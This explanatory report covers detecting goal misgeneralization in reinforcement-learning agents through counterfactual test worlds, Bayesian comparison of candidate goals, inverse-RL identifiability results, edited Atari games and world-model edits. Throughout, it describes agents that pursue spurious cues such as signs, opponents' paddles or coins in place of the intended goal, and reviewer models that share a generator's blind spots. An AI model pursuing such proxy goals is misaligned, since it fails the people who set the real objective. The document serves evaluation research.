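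Captions of generated buildings might not mention the sign. If the captioning model recognizes exits by their signs, it will write "exit" for a marked exit and "door" for an unmarked one. The counts would then show that the word "exit" correlates with the reward, as it should, and the levels with unmarked exits would look like captioning errors.

The reviewer can therefore share the generator's blind spots, particularly if both learned from similar footage. Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to, because they can share blind spots too. Suppose that each of three models overlooks 20% of spurious correlations. If they err independently, all three miss only 0.8% of them. But if their shared training makes 10% of the correlations look normal to every model, all three miss at least 10%. The language models that Jiang and colleagues compared often gave similar answers, so independence is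 an optimistic assumption. None of the studies discussed here measured how often a reviewer misses spurious correlations produced by a generator trained on the same data.

Simpler tools may be less likely to rely on these expectations. A program that measures colour, brightness and sharpness around each rewarded location uses no assumptions about what an exit should look like, so it will report the green light along with everything else that stands out. In a set of levels where every exit has a sign, it might list a green rectangle, a door frame and a metal handle. All three would predict the reward equally well, so the program would have no basis for removing the rectangle and keeping the door.

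## Can test worlds be built that show which goal an agent pursues?

A designer who suspects that the exit-finding agent follows green signs can copy a building, move the sign to a different door, keep everything else the same and see where the agent goes. The copy is called a *counterfactual test world*. If the agent reliably goes to the exit in the original and to the sign in the copy, moving the sign must have caused the difference. A few such tests can show whether an agent prefers exits to signs, provided the copies are exact, but they can't show whether it follows other cues that stayed with the exit.

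### A matched pair and its controls

Moving the sign separates the two goals, but it also makes the building unfamiliar. If the agent then wanders about, it may be confused rather than looking for something else. More copies of the same building can help to separate these explanations:

| Building | Exit-seeker | Sign-seeker | Agent confused by new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reaches the exit | Reaches the exit | Reaches the exit |
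| Sign moved to another door | Reaches the exit | Goes to the sign | Wanders |
| Exit and sign both moved to that door | Reaches the exit | Reaches the exit | Wanders |
| Sign removed | Reaches the exit | Searches or stands still | May wander |
| Plant moved, sign and exit unchanged | Reaches the exit | Reaches the exit | May wander |

Moving the exit and the sign together is the most useful control. The layout is about as unfamiliar as when only the sign moves, but both goals still lead to the same door. If an agent succeeds in this control but goes to the sign when only the sign moves, confusion about the new layout can't fully explain its choice.

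Moving the plant shows whether the agent reacts to any change at all, as some agents do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) moved the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right, the kind of change people often don't notice. A DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 475.

The two doors should also be about equally far from the start and in different directions, and the designer should swap them in half of the tests. Otherwise the agent may prefer one door because it is on the left, or reach the exit on its way to the sign. In CoinRun, for example, Armstrong and colleagues' scripted player ignored the coin and still got it in 55.5% of levels.

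### Turning behaviour into odds

Let g be a candidate goal and D₁, …, Dₙ the results of n independent tests. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after the tests:

P(g | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ P(g) · P(D₁ | g) · … · P(Dₙ | g).

Suppose that when the sign has moved, an exit-seeker reaches the exit 95% of the time and a sign-seeker 5% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of exit-seeking by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so three exits in three tests multiply them by 19³, or 6,859. A designer who started with even odds would be more than 99.98% sure that the agent prefers exits to signs. Even one who started at 100 to 1 in favour of signs would end at about 69 to 1 in favour of exits.

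Badly placed features make the tests much weaker. In CoinRun, suppose a coin-seeker gets the coin 95% of the time and a player that ignores it gets it 55.5% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds that the agent is a coin-seeker by only 1.7. Three successes multiply the odds by 5, and it would take 17 in a row to multiply them by more than 6,859.

The designer should also record more than success and failure. Suppose the candidates include an agent that gets lost in edited buildings:

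| Agent | Reaches the exit | Goes to the sign | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit-seeker | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Sign-seeker | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Lost agent | 5% | 5% | 90% |

If the agent goes to the sign, the odds that it is a sign-seeker rather than an exit-seeker rise by a factor of 90. If it goes to neither the sign nor the exit, those odds barely change, but the odds that it is a lost agent rather than either of the other two rise by a factor of about 20. Counting both results as failures would hide this difference.

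Now suppose that every exit also has a metal push bar, and that the bar stayed on the exit door in all three tests. An agent that seeks push bars reaches the exit as often as one that seeks exits, so each test multiplies the odds between these two goals by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. If the three goals started out equally likely, exits and push bars now each have a probability of almost 50%, and signs have a probability of about 0.007%. More tests that move only the sign would not change the odds between exits and push bars.

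Testing cues in groups can save effort. If the agent follows exactly one of eight suspected cues, the designer can move four of them to another door and see which door the agent chooses. Halving the remaining candidates each time identifies the cue in three tests, if the agent follows it every time. This doesn't work for an agent that adds up several cues, because a group may attract the agent even if no single cue in it would.

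### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which asks whether an agent with a goal or an aimless "device" better explains a path, formalizes the comparison with a lost agent. On their 20-by-20 grid, they calculated the two probabilities as follows:

1. For the agent explanation, they treated every accessible square as a possible goal, with equal prior probability. For each goal, they calculated how likely the path would be if the agent headed for that square but sometimes moved at random, and they averaged over all rates of random movement from 0 to 1.
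2. For the device explanation, they considered every rule that chooses a move from the type of square directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). They gave these rules equal prior probability and again averaged over rates of random movement.
3. They compared the two totals to get the probability that an agent had produced the path.

The table gives the results for the four kinds of path they constructed. The middle columns hold negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

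| Path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, then a memorized route if the path crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure alone doesn't distinguish between a path that leads to the wrong place and one that follows the goal, so the definition also requires low reward.

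The result also depends on which devices the comparison includes. In this grid, a device responds only to the square in front of it. If the mixture included a reflex that turns towards distant green light, that reflex could explain a sign-seeker's path about as well as a goal could. This may not matter much to the designer of the exit-finding agent, because an agent with that reflex will also fail in a building with a misplaced sign.

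A grid of this size has at most 400 squares that could be the goal, but in a photorealistic building, a goal could be any combination of things the agent can see. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. It is intractable to estimate how likely a path is under each goal by training agents and recording their paths, because this would require training agents on every possible reward.

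However, training reference agents for two or three goals is practical. The designer could train one agent to reach exits in buildings with randomly placed signs, and another to reach the signs. The designer could then run both in the test buildings and replace the assumed 95% and 5% with measured rates. These rates would cover only the goals the designer had thought of.

### Choosing the most informative worlds

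Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* infer a reward function from behaviour, and they have studied which worlds make this possible. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behaviour can leave the reward uncertain. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the best behaviour, so no test can detect the difference. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards explain the behaviour in every world observed so far, as with exits and green signs in the training worlds, but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Testing the agent in a new world can resolve this second kind.

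Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can decide freely how actions lead from one state to another. If there are d states, the experimenter can find the reward of each as follows:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose in each pair between staying and moving to the other. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeat this until one is left.
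2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α by binary search to find where the agent's preference switches.

If the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this method finds all of them to within ε in O(log(d/ε)) experiments, where d is the number of states. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, it takes about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

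In practice, experimenters can usually choose only from a limited set of worlds. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule, which chooses the world whose least informative result would rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this rule is nearly as informative as the best strategy if the experimenter can run only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

The test of the rule used a simulated agent in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where one square was worth 10 points and five others were worth 1 each. The experimenter could change only the walls. With the best single maze tried, the largest error in any square's estimated reward was more than 5 points. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule, the largest error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy rule needed only 16 mazes to reduce the error to 0.97.

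One of their examples shows how distance can reveal how strong a preference is. The agent prefers square x to square y in some mazes, but chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The designer of the exit-finding agent could similarly vary the distances to the sign and the exit to find out how far the agent will walk past a sign to reach an unmarked exit.

Both theorems assume that the agent behaves optimally in every test world and that its reward never changes. The main analysis also assumes that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, although Amin and Singh extend the greedy method to single paths. If a trained agent gets lost in a new maze, an experimenter using the method may wrongly infer that its goal is to reach dead ends.

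Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes. In their setting, a human expert demonstrates a task in worlds that the learner selects. They assume that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c · Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the best return that can follow the action. A larger c means fewer mistakes. The learner keeps a probability distribution P over possible rewards R and selects the world T that solves

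max_T min_π E_{R∼P} [V*(R, T) − V(π; R, T)].

V* is the best possible return in that world, and V is the return of policy π. The expression is the average loss of the policy that best compromises between the candidate rewards. The learner chooses the world where even this policy has a high average loss.

Suppose a designer applies the method to the exit-finding agent, treating the agent as the expert and assuming that its goal is equally likely to be the exit or the sign. In a building with a sign above the exit, one route satisfies both goals, so the loss is zero. As with regret, the loss is also zero if every door is locked. If the sign and the exit are at opposite ends of the building and the agent has time to reach only one, any policy loses 0.5 on average. The method therefore selects this building without needing a rule against impossible ones.

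Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the true reward is among the candidates and the loss is zero in every available world, a policy that is optimal for the average of the candidate rewards is also optimal for the true reward. But a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent does. If nobody included push bars among the candidates, the method would never choose a world to test for them.

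Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The results need different things from the agent:

| Result | Assumption about the agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh, any world allowed | Acts optimally for one fixed reward in every world | A logarithmic number of experiments finds the reward, apart from its scale and a constant |
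| Amin and Singh, limited set of worlds | The same | Greedy selection is nearly as informative as the best strategy |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Has one fixed reward among the candidates and usually takes good actions | If no world leaves a loss, the average candidate reward gives optimal behaviour in all of them |
| Cao and colleagues | Balances one fixed reward against randomness in the best possible way | Sufficiently different worlds, or two different discount factors, reveal the reward up to a constant |

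Trained networks meet these assumptions only approximately. Preferences were mostly consistent across Brown and Young's 276 pairwise tests, which supports treating an agent as if it had a fixed reward within one kind of maze. There is less reason to expect this when the buildings look quite different from those in training.

### Edited Atari games

The largest sets of edited worlds come from old video games. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides 50 variations of 16 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in their memory, for example to change an object's colour or freeze it in place.

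An edited version of Pong tests whether an agent follows its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it back. The ball and the agent's paddle work as before. The average score of a PPO agent trained on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. A PPO agent trained on the edited game scored 18.1 there, so the edit had not made the game too hard for this kind of agent.

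Delfosse and colleagues also tested human players, who scored −13.7 in the original game and −12.2 in the edited one. The edit did not lower their scores, but they lost badly in both versions, so the retrained agent is the more convincing control.

Retraining an agent in the test world can still leave the original agent's goal unclear. In the game Kangaroo, the player climbs towards a young kangaroo while monkeys attack. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, human scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200, while the PPO agent's fell from 1,838 to zero. The agent might have been looking for monkeys to punch, which earns points, or it might never have learned to climb to the top. An agent trained without the monkeys also scored zero, so comparing the two agents doesn't show which explanation is right.

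Blüml and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games. They tested more kinds of agent and ran a larger study with human players, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. The table shows typical scores for three agents:

| Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
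| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Fishing Derby: fish on different sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
| Boxing: player's character turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |

People did better in 13 of the 15 edited games. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than most of the other agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15, and the other agents did worse overall. But IMPALA held up well in the first three games in the table, so these shortcuts are not inevitable.

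The researchers attribute the drops to agents that choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The human scores support their claim that most of the edited games are not harder. One exception is Bank Heist, where the edit adds police cars that constantly chase the player. Human scores fell slightly in that game, and the scores of all five agents tested fell to zero.

A lower score does not identify the agent's goal. In Boxing, an agent may score lower because it can't recognize its own character after a change of colour, not because it is pursuing something else. Even in Pong, the score shows only that the agent missed the ball. Recording the position of its paddle would be more informative, because the paddle will stay level with the motionless opponent if the agent is following the opponent and move erratically if the agent is confused.

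### Copies made by a generative model

The Atari edits leave the rest of the game unchanged because the same program keeps running. A world model has no such program, but it can start two runs from the same picture. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, used one picture of a forest with two houses and told a SIMA agent to open the red door in one run and the blue door in another. These runs are a matched pair with the same starting scene and different instructions, but the scene may not stay the same as each run continues. In one of their published outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

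Genie 3 also lets users edit a world during a run. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe "promptable world events", text prompts that change the world and let users model counterfactuals. Their description gives no figure for how much of the rest of the scene stays the same. To test the exit-finding agent, a designer might use the prompt "move the green sign to the door on the left". The designer would need to know that the sign had moved and that the exit, doors and corridors had not changed.

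Recent benchmarks suggest that this is difficult. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models on 319 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair started from the same real picture and differed in one physical detail, such as how hard a car brakes. A vision-language model judged whether each video followed its prompt, obeyed physics and preserved the shared scene, and whether the two videos differed in the right way. No model scored above 52% on the paired comparison, and the four open-source models scored about 28%. The scores combine these criteria, so they don't isolate how well the models preserved the background. Models scored higher when the change had a dramatic visible effect (40.4% for force) than when the effect was subtle (14.2% for surface friction).

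*FORCE* (Suraj K., 2026) presents a model in which a user can remove or change the interaction between two objects. The paper scores how closely the effects of these edits match a simulator's response. The model scored 0.19 to 0.37 when it worked from video, while the same architecture scored 0.57 to 0.85 with exact object positions, so the main limit was how precisely the model could locate objects. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) provides correct outcomes for tests of this kind. It contains 2,832 variants of simulated scenes, each run separately in a simulator, in which one object is deleted, moved, resized or given a different mass.

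These works mostly examine whether an edit has the right effect. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, propose a direct measure of whether everything else stays the same. A world model uses random noise to generate each frame, so two runs normally differ even without an edit. Ma and colleagues store the noise from the original run and reuse it in the edited one. They then add up the differences outside the area that the edit should affect:

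L = Σ_t d(x′_t ⊙ (1 − D_t), x_t ⊙ (1 − D_t)).

Here x_t is a frame of the original run after the edit point, x′_t is the matching frame of the edited run, and d measures how different they are. The mask D_t is 1 wherever the edit should have an effect, and ⊙ applies the mask to each pixel. If L is zero, the unedited parts are identical in both runs. An ordinary simulator can provide the mask by running the scene with and without the change.

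This measure fails when the edit changes the camera's path, because the mask then covers the whole frame. The exit-finding agent sees the building from its own position, so the two runs are no longer comparable once it takes a different route. A designer could check the edit by replaying the same recorded movements in both copies before letting the agent choose its own route. Ma and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in a small gridworld.

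In *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (Shen, Maksutova and colleagues, 2025), a language model predicts how a requested change, such as removing an object, would affect the scene over time, and a video model then generates the result. This could help when a change has complicated consequences, but it could also add unwanted ones if the language model treats a door without a sign as no longer an exit.

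The training correlation may spoil the test. If a world model has learned that green signs mark exits, it may generate an exit under the sign wherever the designer puts the sign. Suppose this happens in 20% of edited buildings, and either agent then reaches an exit 95% of the time. A sign-seeker's success rate rises from 5% to 23%, so three successes multiply the odds that the agent seeks exits by about 70 instead of 6,859. If all three tests use the same building, and the edit either works in all of them or fails in all of them, three successes multiply those odds by only 5.

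Test sets can be small, which makes these errors easier to catch. A person can check the doors in 50 edited buildings, but not in the millions used for training. The designer could also build the test worlds in an ordinary simulator, where moving a sign moves nothing else. The simulator's graphics might differ from those the agent saw in training, so the control in which the exit and sign move together would matter even more.

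### Who suggests the candidate goals?

People usually propose the candidate goals, and they tend to suggest features that look suspicious. Someone who has watched the exit-finding agent may think of the sign but not the push bar. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention work by He and Dragan that automates part of this process. A program looks for unusual worlds in which a designer's provisional reward fails, but a person still has to recognize the failure before the designer revises the reward.

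If the generator is hand-written, a script could change each named parameter in turn and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes, so no person would have to choose which cues to test. With 200 parameters and a 5% significance threshold, about 10 would appear to matter by chance even if none did, so the script should retest every parameter that appears to matter. The script would miss regularities that have no parameter of their own, such as the wall beside the coin in CoinRun.

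A language model could suggest goals after reading the levels' code or descriptions of their images. Delfosse and colleagues used one for a related task, asking it to write a reward for the game Seaquest that favours rescuing divers over shooting enemies. A designer could ask for 50 candidate rewards for the exit-finding agent and create a test for each. People would not have to review the training worlds, but the language model may miss the same correlations as the generator.

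Another option is to search for worlds in which two trained agents disagree. It does not require anyone to name a goal:

1. Train several agents in the same worlds with different random seeds.
2. Edit levels automatically and keep those in which the agents reliably go to different places.
3. Use the reward to check which agents still achieve the intended goal.

If the agents go to different doors after an edit moves the push bar, the search has found a cue that nobody suggested. It will also find irrelevant disagreements, such as when agents choose different exits that are equally far away. The last step needs a reward that stays correct in the edited worlds. If a model judges success and mistakes signs for exits, a person has to decide which agent is right. The impossibility results show that more data from the same ambiguous worlds cannot replace that decision.

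The search can find only cues on which the agents differ. If 90% of random seeds produce a sign-seeker and the rest produce an exit-seeker, two agents have different goals only 18% of the time. Ten agents include at least one of each 65% of the time. If every seed produces a sign-seeker, adding more agents doesn't help. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained from different seeds all tended to run past the coin, so comparing them might have revealed very little.
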